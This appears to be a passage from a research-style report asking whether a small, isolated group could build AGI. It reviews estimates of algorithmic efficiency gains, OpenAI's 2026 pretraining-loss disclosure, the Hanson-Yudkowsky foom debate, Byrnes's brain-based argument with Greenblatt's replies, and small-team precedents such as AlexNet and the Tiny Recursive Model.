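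One objection is that the result depends on inefficient models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3. If the first model to reach some score wasted nine tenths of its compute, the next competent model would look ten times more efficient without using any new method, and nobody could repeat that gain the following year. Scher's own forecast for the next year was about 20 times, well below his headline figure, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

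This kind of progress matters to a group that only wants to match an existing model. But part of it probably comes from distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's outputs, since developers don't usually count the teacher's training compute in the student's total. A group without access to the teacher wouldn't get that saving.

### What small experiments found

Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which discoveries produced Ho's factor of 22,000. They began with ablations, experiments that change or remove one component of a system to see how much it contributes. They tested components of a small Transformer, including the optimizer (the rule for adjusting the weights), the normalization (which keeps numbers inside the network in a manageable range) and the method for tracking word order. For each version, they measured the compute needed to reach the same loss, a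 score for how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

Most of the changes were worth less than a factor of 2, and common schedules for adjusting the learning rate hardly differed. Going from an LSTM, the main kind of language model before the Transformer, to a modern Transformer gave a measured gain of 7.9, while multiplying the gains from the separate changes would give 21.7. Multiplying the 7.9 by other researchers' estimates of 2 for a design called mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens brings the total to about 76, which leaves a factor of roughly 290 unexplained.

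Their explanation is that the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. To test it, they trained Transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformers to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Olmo 3 is over a thousand times bigger than the largest of these models. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, an old Nvidia data-center chip, so a basement group could do this research.

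The fitted curves show how this difference would grow. Text is partly unpredictable, so no model can get its loss down to zero, and the team put the floor at 1.9. Above that floor:

Transformer: loss − 1.9 = 86.2 × compute<sup>−0.093</sup>

LSTM: loss − 1.9 = 39.7 × compute<sup>−0.067</sup>

To match the Transformer's loss, the LSTM needs compute that grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows as its compute to the power 0.39, or by a factor of about 2.4 for every tenfold increase in its training compute. When the team removed the components that researchers had added to Transformers since 2017, the exponent barely changed, so those additions seem to save about the same proportion of compute at every size tested.

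The second change whose benefit depends on scale is in how developers divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that the number of weights and the number of tokens should grow in equal proportion, which became known as the "Chinchilla" rule. Kaplan's team erred partly because its experiments were small. The two rules give similar results at that size but diverge as budgets grow. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, switching to the Chinchilla rule cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2.3 for a year's work on one RTX 5090, about 7 for a year's work on the eight-H100 server, and about 270 for a run the size of Grok 4's.

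The paper takes 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023. Extending these results to that budget gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold over LSTMs. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, the Chinchilla rule 3.7 and everything else 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, the first two, whose benefits depend on scale, account for 88 percent of the gain. At 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold, which is less than hardware's improvement of about 32-fold over ten years if it followed Moore's law.

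The 3,360 figure is fragile because the largest runs used on the order of 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, so the team had to extend its curves about 100,000-fold. If the gap between the two exponents were 25 percent wider or narrower, with the curves still passing through the measured loss at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total would fall anywhere from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930. LSTMs might also scale better if researchers had spent as many years tuning them as they have spent on Transformers. The finding that the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain is more secure than the total, because it held under every variation the team tried.

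The benefit of mixture of experts may also depend on scale. These models have many sub-networks, or experts, and use only a few of them for each token, so they can store more knowledge without doing more arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues treat the benefit as a factor of 2 at every scale, although they note that newer ways of choosing the number of experts might depend on scale. Krajewski and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* that the advantage over an ordinary Transformer grows with model size and training budget. Memory is a further problem for a basement builder, because the machine has to hold every expert, including the idle ones.

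### How small is a basement?

Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with large budgets have gained far more from algorithmic progress than small ones. But their small scale is extremely small, and a basement group can work well above it. An RTX 5090 running at 40 percent of its peak performs 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP in about two minutes. The eight-H100 server could perform 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, the budget at which the gain is 3,360, in about seven weeks. In a year, the gaming card could get somewhat more than half of that gain if the curves hold. A basement group today can match the training compute of many notable models from a few years ago, and it gets most of the benefit that their developers got from Transformers.

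The group can't keep increasing its budget, and much of the measured progress depended on doing so. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer that trains the same kind of Transformer every year but spends more each time. Its efficiency seems to rise by about 63 percent a year when compared with LSTMs, because the Transformer's advantage grows with every larger run, but it doesn't rise at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. A builder with a fixed budget gains once from switching to Transformers, and after that only when somebody discovers something new.

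### Algorithms, hardware tuning and data

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes (2026) tries to work out how much people are still discovering. He sorts the improvements in language models by kind and guesses how much each contributed. He says he wrote the post quickly and has never trained a language model, so his numbers are rough.

He thinks improvements to the core learning algorithm have been surprisingly small. Excluding the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, he thinks they probably add up to less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. He estimates a factor of 2 or 3 from mixture of experts, less than 1.5 from five smaller changes that Gundlach and colleagues examined, and another 2 from tricks their paper doesn't cover. All of these improvements are available to anyone who reads the papers.

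Another set of methods lets a model take in long documents. The original Transformer could do this in principle, but it needed so much memory that the chips were idle most of the time. Developers have since found forms of attention that use less memory, and ways to adapt a model trained on short texts to long ones with little extra training. Byrnes thinks these methods are very important but doesn't know how to quantify their effect. They should help a small group a lot, because gaming cards have little memory.

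Hardware tuning makes the same arithmetic run faster on a particular machine. FlashAttention, a faster way of computing attention, apparently tripled the speed of some training setups. Byrnes guesses that tuning might give a 20-fold speedup over a careless first attempt and perhaps a 3-fold speedup over a version that engineers have already worked on for months. The gains are limited because no chip can exceed 100 percent of its capacity. Companies keep tuning mainly because each larger cluster brings new bottlenecks. A group with one server has fewer of those bottlenecks, so it has less to gain from tuning.

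Byrnes suspects this explains a much higher estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that the gain was about 4 times a year. Suppose a company adds chips, its efficiency drops from 60 to 40 percent of peak, and its engineers bring it back to 60. Amodei might count that as a gain of 1.5 times. Also counting the added chips would count some of the same progress twice, because the engineers only restored the earlier efficiency. Byrnes is unsure what Amodei meant, and acknowledges that Amodei knows far more about training than he does.

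For the last ingredient, data, Byrnes draws on Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Companies pay experts to write training material, have strong models write more of it, and filter out bad text. Experiments like Gundlach and colleagues' mostly miss these improvements because they score every model by its loss on the same collection of text. Millidge does see signs that algorithms themselves, apart from data, have begun to matter more, citing new optimizers and changes to model design at companies such as DeepSeek.

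Patel and Han measured the effect of data directly. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model design and a public collection of text, then trained the designs on the collections in different combinations. They scored the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. The largest runs used 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, which an RTX 5090 can do in about 33 hours. At that size, switching from the 2019 data to the 2025 data multiplied efficiency by 12, while switching from GPT-2's design to OLMo 2's multiplied it by 3.7. Together, the two changes multiplied efficiency by 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. That is well below 44, the product of the separate gains.

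Data may be an exception to the rule that large developers gain most. A small model can't store much, so it benefits from carefully chosen training data. A large model can learn from a lot of mediocre text, and strict filtering may even harm it by leaving so little that it has to train on the same pages dozens of times. Patel and Han also suggest that much of the work on model design made very large training runs possible, which doesn't help somebody who can't afford one. But their data gain came mostly from selecting better pages from the same web crawl, and there is a limit to how much better selection can help.

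### GPT-2 for $73

In early 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week. At $8 per chip per hour, that cost about $43,000. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, has since written nanochat, a small open program for training a language model. Training with it for three hours on a machine with eight H100s costs $73 by his account, and produces a model that matches GPT-2 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests.

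Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold difference might break down like this:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (hardware tuning) × 8 (data) = 600

The first factor follows from Epoch's estimate that a dollar buys 30 percent more computing power each year. The rest are guesses he chose to fit his account, and he says he didn't check them in detail. He gives data the largest share because GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while nanochat is trained on carefully filtered educational text. Educational text also prepares a model well for tests of knowledge and reasoning, so equal scores on CORE don't mean the two models are equally good at everything.

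Excluding the gains from cheaper hardware, the improvement is a factor of 100 in seven years, or about 1.9 times a year. At Ho's rate, it would have been a factor of about 2,000. But the run is small enough for the eight-chip server to finish in an afternoon, and the RTX 5090 could do the same arithmetic in about five days. So one person with a gaming PC could now train a model that took a well-funded company a week on specialized chips in 2019. That model, GPT-2, could do little more than write coherent paragraphs, and there is no comparable demonstration for a model near the frontier.

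### What OpenAI disclosed in November 2026

These estimates are of little use for judging progress in 2026, when frontier developers seem to have improved their pretraining much faster. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's pretraining results in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It gives the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on code from the company's codebase that was kept out of their training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics scored about 0.76.

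*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast.

A fall in loss isn't a compute-equivalent gain, so this doesn't establish a sevenfold jump in algorithmic progress. Pachocki didn't say how much compute went into each model, so outsiders can't separate the effect of better methods from that of bigger runs. He attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation, though he says AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models.

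A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), offers one explanation for the steep part of the curve in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of ordinary research at once and also use computing power that had been building up. If so, the steep part is partly a backlog, and progress shouldn't continue at that rate. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that compute efficiency, rather than more compute, is a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

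Pretraining loss also doesn't measure improvements made after pretraining. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI. He notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. For open-weight models, this later work accounts for a large part of the total improvement. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity and found that their scores on Epoch's capabilities index still rose 52 percent as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall.

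For a small group, the most important fact about OpenAI's disclosure may be that Pachocki published the scores but not the methods that produced them. It's useful to know that much better pretraining is possible, but readers don't learn how to do it. Pachocki also says deep learning has a long history of simple insights that researchers missed for years, and he thinks AI could conceivably produce an avalanche of pretraining advances as soon as 2027. A small group could easily copy a simple insight if it leaked, but an advance that only works on a huge cluster wouldn't help them even if OpenAI published it.

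### What a fixed budget gains

Grok 4's training run took about 5,000 times as much computation as the eight-H100 server can do in a year. The table shows how long each rate of progress would take to close that gap if the hardware stayed the same.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Years to close a 5,000-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes, core learning algorithms since 2018 | 1.3 | 32 |
| Patel and Han, small runs, models and data together | 1.57 | 19 |
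| Nanochat against GPT-2, leaving out hardware | 1.9 | 13 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | 3 | 8 |
| MIRI, Scher's forecast for catching up | 20 | 3 |
| MIRI, Scher's weighted average | 60 | 2 |

Which row applies depends on what the group can borrow. Scher's rates come from commercial models whose developers had private data, expensive post-training and often the outputs of larger models to learn from. A group that can download strong models gets some of the same help. A group that works only from papers and public data should probably expect a rate closer to 1.57 or 1.9. Those rates come from training runs much smaller than the group would need, and nobody knows whether they hold at larger sizes. They might be higher if new scale-dependent methods appear, or lower because careful data selection matters less for big models.

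Even the slow rates depend on experiments that no basement group could do. Byrnes points out that exposing the error in Kaplan's rule took a series of massive training runs. Gundlach and colleagues add that some methods may make small models worse but large ones better, so a builder who tests only on small models would reject them. A group that reads about such a method can use it in its main run without repeating the tests. If companies keep their results secret, the group has to wait for someone else to rediscover or leak them.

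All these figures describe language models. For the brain-like algorithm that Byrnes expects, the gains from better data would hardly matter, and he thinks researchers could test ideas far faster than they can now. The number of discoveries still missing matters much more for such a system than the yearly reductions in computing power shown in the table.

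## Is the missing part of AGI a few ideas or thousands of improvements?

Cheaper hardware and more efficient training only help a group that knows what to train. If AGI is a few ideas away, a handful of clever people might have those ideas before anyone else does. If it is thousands of improvements away, a small group could not make them all and would have to rely on other people's work until almost the end.

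Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008, and their posts appear in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Both thought machine intelligence would be extremely important, but they disagreed about whether one project could get far ahead of everyone else.

### Hanson's example and Yudkowsky's ten insights

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool, which has a set of tools that help improve one another. It asks investors for millions so it can keep improving the tools in private until its costs are so low that it can take over most industries.

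The closest real attempt Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's. In 1962 Engelbart described how computers could help people build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that worked on this for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Despite this head start, the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that the team would have done much better even if it could have seen modern software. He wrote that besides a few key insights, most tools need "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users.

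Yudkowsky thought the difference was how quickly a project's output feeds back into its own work. A computer mouse makes a programmer a little faster but doesn't change the programmer's brain. An AI that finds a better way to think can use it to look for the next improvement.

Yudkowsky also thought few insights were left to find. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a review of both men's predictions, quotes him as putting the number missing at "about ten", of which perhaps only one or two are important. Hanson accepted that some insights are large, but he expected their sizes to follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few big ones. He thought the big ones came too rarely for anyone to plan on finding them.

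The two also disagreed about what insights are worth without accumulated knowledge, which Hanson called "content". Yudkowsky pointed out that humans had outcompeted animals that had millions of years more practice, and credited the design of the human brain. Hanson expected that ordinary people would outcompete people with better-designed brains who lived alone in a forest, because the ordinary people could draw on the rest of civilization.

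Yudkowsky and Hanson's last big disagreement was over whether AI projects would be able to use each other's improvements. Yudkowsky expected an improvement to stay with the project that made it, because every project at the AI conferences of the time seemed to have its own design. Hanson expected designs to converge, as car designs had, so that an improvement made in one place would work everywhere and the whole economy would advance together.

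### What happened after 2008

Hanson was right that AI systems could share improvements. Most leading systems now use Transformers, and a better Transformer helps with speech and images as well as text. People can also combine two related models by averaging their weights. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* also sides with Hanson on computing power, since Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind as smart as a person's could run on a 2008 desktop, or maybe one from 1996. Yudkowsky did better on Cyc, a project to build an AI by entering facts by hand. Hanson thought it was promising, but it achieved very little.

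The evidence on how much human knowledge AGI needs is mixed. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go better than any person without studying human games. Yudkowsky said this fitted his view much better than Hanson's. Hanson called it very weak evidence, because he had always allowed that narrow tools could progress quickly without human knowledge. Language models are far more general than AlphaGo Zero, but their developers train them on a large share of everything people have written.

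The reviewer sides with Hanson on the number of insights, partly because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described GPT-4 as a hundred little improvements on GPT-3. But the first system to reach a new level often contains fixes that later versions don't need, so a count made at the time may be too high. Measurements by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the Transformer and the Chinchilla rule produced most of the efficiency gain, while most other changes did little. Their summary, *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, suggests that growth in computing power may explain more of the apparent progress than a long series of small inventions does.

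Both men were partly wrong. A few ideas did matter much more than the rest, as Yudkowsky expected, but they helped most in training runs far too large for a basement. They also came from a field where researchers published their work. Google researchers published the Transformer design, and DeepMind's team found the Chinchilla rule by correcting a result that OpenAI had published.

This count leaves out most of what developers do after pretraining. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress* argues that these later methods are efficiency gains too, because a small model with them can match a larger one without them. The commenter credits reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, one of these methods, for most of models' ability in advanced mathematics and programming. That method could count as one idea or hundreds, depending on whether we include the work of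 making it reliable.

If AGI is a different kind of AI from language models, as Byrnes expects, we can't tell from the history of language models what it would need.

### The argument from the brain

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes argues that a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" exists and that nobody has found it. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. The cortex consists of about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers. Byrnes takes it to be a single learning algorithm, more or less the same throughout, which starts out random and gets its abilities from experience.
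2. Someone who doubts this can consider the whole brain instead. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, which is rather small. There also wasn't much evolution between chimpanzees and us.
3. This one design, with no modifications, invented farming, science, computers and rockets, none of which has much to do with life on the African savannah. So a general learner doesn't need a new design for each trade. A person who wants to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets the hang of it within hours.
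4. Nobody knows how the cortex works. There are dozens of theories about what its layers do, they contradict each other, and the simulations built on them are toys. If one of the theories were complete and correct, programmers could use it to build a system that does what the cortex does.

Byrnes concludes that there is a very different learning algorithm still to discover, and that it can scale to AGI because it already produces general intelligence in people.

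The human genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes. Even at the low estimate of 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the brain has more than 10,000 synapses for every bit in the genome. So the genome can't contain a list of the brain's connections, only rules for growing and adjusting them. This is good evidence that nobody has to program an AGI's skills one by one.

The genome's small size is weak evidence that the rules are few. One percent of the genome is still 7.5 megabytes, as much as several thousand pages of text. A commenter on Byrnes's post supposes that the brain depends on 20 different innovations, each hard to discover, and points out that the genome has plenty of room for them. Even a method that is short to describe can take a long time to find. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who wrote the longest reply to Byrnes, says that a 30-page guide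 could explain the core of a modern language model, but that working it out took many years of research. He also thinks the brain is much more complicated than a language model.

The third step leaves out how people invented all those things. The inventors of rockets had brains like those of people who lived before farming, but they could draw on thousands of years of other people's results. This is Hanson's point about the forest, and it suggests that a good learning algorithm isn't enough without a civilization to learn from. This may not be much of an obstacle for a small group, though. Byrnes expects an AGI to start with very little knowledge and read up on whatever it needs, and most of that material is on the internet.

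Another commenter disputes the claim that the cortex's algorithm is unknown. He cites Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning and thinks machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several designs quite unlike the Transformer now perform about as well as it does, but not much better, which suggests that scale limits them all. If he is right, there may be no missing core, and progress depends on larger training runs. But the designs could also have similar limits because they all lack the same thing. No one has yet explained how people learn language from a tiny fraction of the text that any of these models needs.

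### Up to 30 person-years, after the hard part

Byrnes guesses that once the new kind of AI is "clearly relevant" to AGI, it will take only 0 to 30 person-years of research to reach superintelligence, meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. He contrasts this with AI 2027, a scenario in which language models take over AI research. In his reading, the same progress takes millions of person-years in that scenario, with AI systems doing much of the work.

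Five people in a basement could do 30 person-years of work in six years, but even one million person-years would take them 200,000 years.

But Byrnes starts counting only once the method is "clearly relevant", meaning that many people see it as a path to AGI in the very near future, or use it widely for intellectual work, or that it produces impressive things which existing AI can't. He writes that reaching that point "takes a lot of work", and thinks it is most of the work. Researchers have already spent decades and billions of dollars trying to understand the cortex without getting there. In 2025 he guessed that the new kind of AI would arrive in 5 to 25 years. So his estimate applies to a group that picks up the method when it is nearly finished, or one that has somehow done the earlier work itself. It doesn't mean that five people starting today could build AGI in six years.

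Byrnes expects a brain-like system to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence in two years or less, partly because it would have to learn from scratch. Language models get good quickly by imitating human text, but it is then unclear how to take them far beyond what people already know. A brain-like system would learn more like AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, did in chess and Go. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player was hard, but making it superhuman took little extra research. Byrnes also expects that once somebody understands the brain in outline, about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers on its details will suddenly become useful.

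However, a new method gets little attention or money until it can do things that language models can't. As language models improve, a rival must be more advanced before anyone calls it clearly relevant, and less work is left after that. This makes Byrnes's number more plausible but less useful for estimating the total effort.

### Why hasn't anyone found it?

Byrnes responds to the objection that if a much better kind of AI were possible, somebody would probably have found it by now, given how much money it would make. He associates this objection with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who debated the speed of AI progress with Yudkowsky in 2021. Byrnes concedes that valuable technologies rarely appear through a sudden breakthrough that could have come years earlier, but his exceptions include wheeled suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat that became popular in 2025. He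 also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous math problem that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize, even though its proof might turn out to be short and elegant.

The Riemann hypothesis is a better comparison than the suitcase or the bat, because many brilliant people have tried to prove it, while few were trying to improve suitcases or bats. But if the missing algorithm is that hard to find, an isolated group is unlikely to find it either. Its best hope is that nearly everyone else is looking in the wrong place, and Byrnes thinks the industry is too focused on language models.

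Another commenter found the same facts reassuring. If language models don't lead to AGI, he saw no reason to expect anything better within 5 or 10 years, since neuroscience is an old field and hasn't found the brain's algorithm. Someone replied that computing power has only just become cheap enough to search for it. They estimated that 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, perhaps as much computation as a brain does in a lifetime, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost around $30,000 in 2030, so far more people could afford to test an idea at that scale. They still gave AGI only about a 20 percent chance within ten years if progress on language models stalled.

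### Greenblatt's case for slow refinement

Greenblatt thinks the "somebody would have found it" argument is a weak version of a better one. He thinks companies would first run inefficient early versions of the new method on big clusters, and that making it as efficient as the brain would then take a long time.

He also expects developers to mix old and new methods. They could train an early brain-like system on a huge amount of human text, or attach it to a language model, and get something useful before the new method was good enough by itself. Progress would then look gradual from outside, and large companies would have time to notice it and invest.

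Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. He argues that if a reflex made Alice repeat whatever Bob says whenever the same situation came up, she would probably understand less than if she asked Bob what he meant. He thinks learning to predict what Bob will say is useful, but different from imitation. Greenblatt answers that people do learn from imitation, whatever we call it, and that developers only need some way to use human data, even if the brain's own algorithm can't use it directly. Greenblatt's argument seems stronger, because developers have a strong incentive to try every combination and Byrnes has to assume that none of them works well.

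They also interpret the history of Go differently. Greenblatt notes that programs took many years to get from weak play to the best human level. He estimates that AlphaZero needed 30 to 300 times as much computation to become strongly superhuman as to match a skilled player. If an eight-H100 server could train a system with skilled human abilities in a week, a run with 300 times as much computation would take almost six years. So even if getting from skilled human to strongly superhuman abilities needs hardly any research, it could take more computing power than a basement has.

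Byrnes compared today's language models to the Go programs that played quite well until the far better AlphaGo replaced them, though he called the analogy imperfect. Greenblatt pointed out that, if AI followed the same pattern, language models would first automate a large share of human work, and the new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two, using vast computing resources. A small group in a basement would not have those resources.

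Christiano's work suggests a related objection, that AI would rise gradually because its advantages over people, such as speed and the ability to copy itself, could make up for its weaknesses before it reaches human level. Byrnes answers that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that takes years to fix and holds the system below superintelligence without making it useless, and he can't think of one.

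The commenter with the 20 innovations suggests that because evolution works in small steps, and each step has to be useful to spread, the brain's algorithm probably has parts that help individually. An AI with only some of those parts might be no more capable than an unskilled worker, or might be extremely expensive to run, and finding the remaining parts would be the bottleneck. Someone else replied that engineers developed the steam engine step by step, but a person who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in. Byrnes answers that a system missing important parts wouldn't be "clearly relevant" in the first place.

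Both replies show that sudden success is possible, but neither shows that it is likely. Byrnes returned to the question in February 2026 in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which describes two schools of thought. One holds that researchers quickly get close to the best a method can do with the available data and hardware. The other holds that refinements worth many factors of ten take thousands of person-years to find. Byrnes thinks language models fit the first school better, for the same reasons that he estimates their algorithmic progress to be low. He adds that this depends on whether he is right about that history, which he calls a big "if", and that analogies of this kind aren't strong evidence anyway.

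### Have language models overtaken the argument?

In 2025 Byrnes also responded to the objection that language models would reach superintelligence before any rival method was ready. He said he didn't believe it, "not soon, not ever", and declined to argue the point. Another objection was that language-model agents would discover the new method themselves. He expected them to help human researchers the way a programming library does. If they did discover it alone, he said, he wasn't sure he would care, because he was worried about what would happen after the discovery.

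Language models have improved a lot since then. In Mollick's trial, Fable 5.2 got partway through a small version of Byrnes's business test, and other models have solved open problems in mathematics.

Byrnes responded to this kind of progress in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), arguing that models still get most of their abilities from imitating people. Reinforcement learning makes a large practical difference, but he thinks it adds very little information and mostly teaches a model when to use strategies it already learned from human text.

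He gives an example of how a small change can look like a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 10 percent of the time. Its chance of solving the whole problem is 0.1<sup>20</sup>, or effectively zero. If training raises the success rate to 95 percent per step, the chance becomes 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 percent. The model can now solve a problem it never solved before, although it could already get each step right some of the time.

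A commenter objected that general reasoning skills may take up far less space than the facts a model knows and still be what makes it capable. Byrnes broadly agreed, and acknowledged that some of the experiments he relied on were old and used weaker models than today's.

He still thinks people can figure things out over long periods in a way that language models can't, "not now and not ever". He says he is stating this without defending it, and that he finds it hard to turn into predictions about what future models will or won't do. This is the weakest part of his position, because he hasn't said where the limit is, and each new thing language models learn to do makes a permanent limit less likely.

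But the progress of language models is little evidence for or against Byrnes's other claim, that a simpler and far more efficient algorithm exists. If he is wrong about language models but right about the brain, AGI would probably come out of a data center first, and the efficient version that fits in a basement would come later, perhaps with AI researchers doing much of the work.

### What would settle it

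A language model that founded a company and ran it for years without human help would refute Byrnes's claim about language models. His claim about the last stretch before superintelligence is harder to test in advance, because he expects the new method to stay obscure until shortly before then, with perhaps a few niche uses and some enthusiastic supporters. The world would look much the same if no such method existed, so a lack of visible progress is almost no evidence for or against his claim.

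The best evidence would come from a partial success. Suppose researchers worked out some of the cortex's algorithm and built a system that learned a language from about as much speech and text as a child gets. If the system became steadily more useful over several years as many teams added parts to it, that would support Hanson and Greenblatt. If it had little practical use until one last change, and then overtook language models within months, that would support Byrnes. Researchers could also remove the parts one at a time. An algorithm with 20 separately useful innovations should get gradually worse, whereas one with a single core should keep most of its ability until they remove the core.

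But the result would come late. If Byrnes is right, anyone who could run this experiment would be at most a couple of years from superintelligence, and publishing it would give another small group most of what it needed to build AGI.

### How much sharing each view requires

Yudkowsky thinks a small group needs the published science of its day plus about ten insights, some of which other people may publish. The group benefits from others' openness but has no reason to publish its own insights.

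Hanson's view implies that a group cut off from the wider economy would fall further and further behind, because its few insights can't replace the thousands that other people are producing. But the convergence he predicted also makes other people's advances easy to adopt, so a group that can still read and download everything might stay fairly close to the leaders, though it couldn't get far ahead of them.

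If Greenblatt is right, a small group would have to rely on other people sharing their research for longer than under the other views. Others would have to find the method, make it work on large clusters, and then publish enough refinements for it to work on hardware that fits in a basement. By then someone else would have automated much of AI research, so the small group would be copying something that already exists.

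Byrnes thinks that, for now, a small group needs what may be decades of shared research into how brains learn, most of it by people who aren't trying to build anything dangerous. Once the resulting method is clearly relevant to AGI, he thinks the group would need almost nothing more, and tens of thousands of groups and organizations around the world would be able to train a superintelligence from scratch.

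## What have individuals and small teams built, and what did they start with?

Several individuals and small teams with modest hardware have matched or beaten much larger organizations, but each started with things other people had already built. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for being cheap, is a useful comparison because a company trained it without starting from anyone else's weights.

### AlexNet

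AlexNet is the best-known AI breakthrough to come from home hardware. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built this image-recognition network with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. Hsu (2025) reports in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code* that Krizhevsky trained it on a computer with two Nvidia cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. He spent a year adjusting its settings and retraining it. According to the website A History of AI, AlexNet won a 2012 photo-labeling contest by 10.8 percentage points, and every other team used features designed by hand.

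The cards were gaming cards that cost about $500 each, and a full training run took around six days. Even running at peak speed the whole time, the cards would have performed less than 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP. An RTX 5090 could do that in under seven hours.

The team's photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li of Stanford started in 2006. Her group gathered images from the internet and paid gig workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label them, which took until 2009. Nvidia had released CUDA, its system for programming graphics cards, in 2007. The training method, backpropagation, had been in print since 1986, and Yann LeCun had already shown that it worked well in the type of network Krizhevsky used. AlexNet therefore belongs at starting point 3, because the team had papers, software and public data but nobody else's weights.

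Krizhevsky worked at home, but he wasn't isolated, since Toronto had been a center of neural-network research for decades. In 2011, DanNet, a Swiss lab's network also trained on graphics cards, won four image-recognition contests that used smaller sets of pictures. If the Toronto students had never tried, somebody else would probably have combined the same ingredients within a few years.

AlexNet is still the best precedent for Byrnes's scenario. Most computer-vision researchers had dismissed neural networks, and two students showed that with enough data and faster chips, these networks could beat everything else. But their rivals weren't spending huge amounts of computing power on a competing method. Grok 4's training run took at least 250 million times as much computation as AlexNet's, so a newcomer today would need a far larger advantage in method to make up for a small machine.

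### The Tiny Recursive Model

More recently, one researcher at a Samsung lab in Montreal introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025). TRM has about 7 million weights, while Olmo 3 has over 4,000 times as many.

She tested it on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two simpler predecessors of the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has two attempts to apply the same rule to a new grid.

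Most language models write out their reasoning one token at a time. TRM instead keeps improving a complete answer:

1. It starts with the puzzle, a provisional answer and some working memory, all stored as numbers.
2. A network with only two layers updates the working memory six times, then uses it to revise the answer.
3. It does this three times to complete one round, and there are up to 16 rounds.
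4. During training, the program compares the answer with the correct one after every round and adjusts the weights.

Using the same small network repeatedly gives the effect of a much deeper one. When Jolicoeur-Martineau added more layers, the results got worse, probably because there were so few puzzles that a larger network memorized them.

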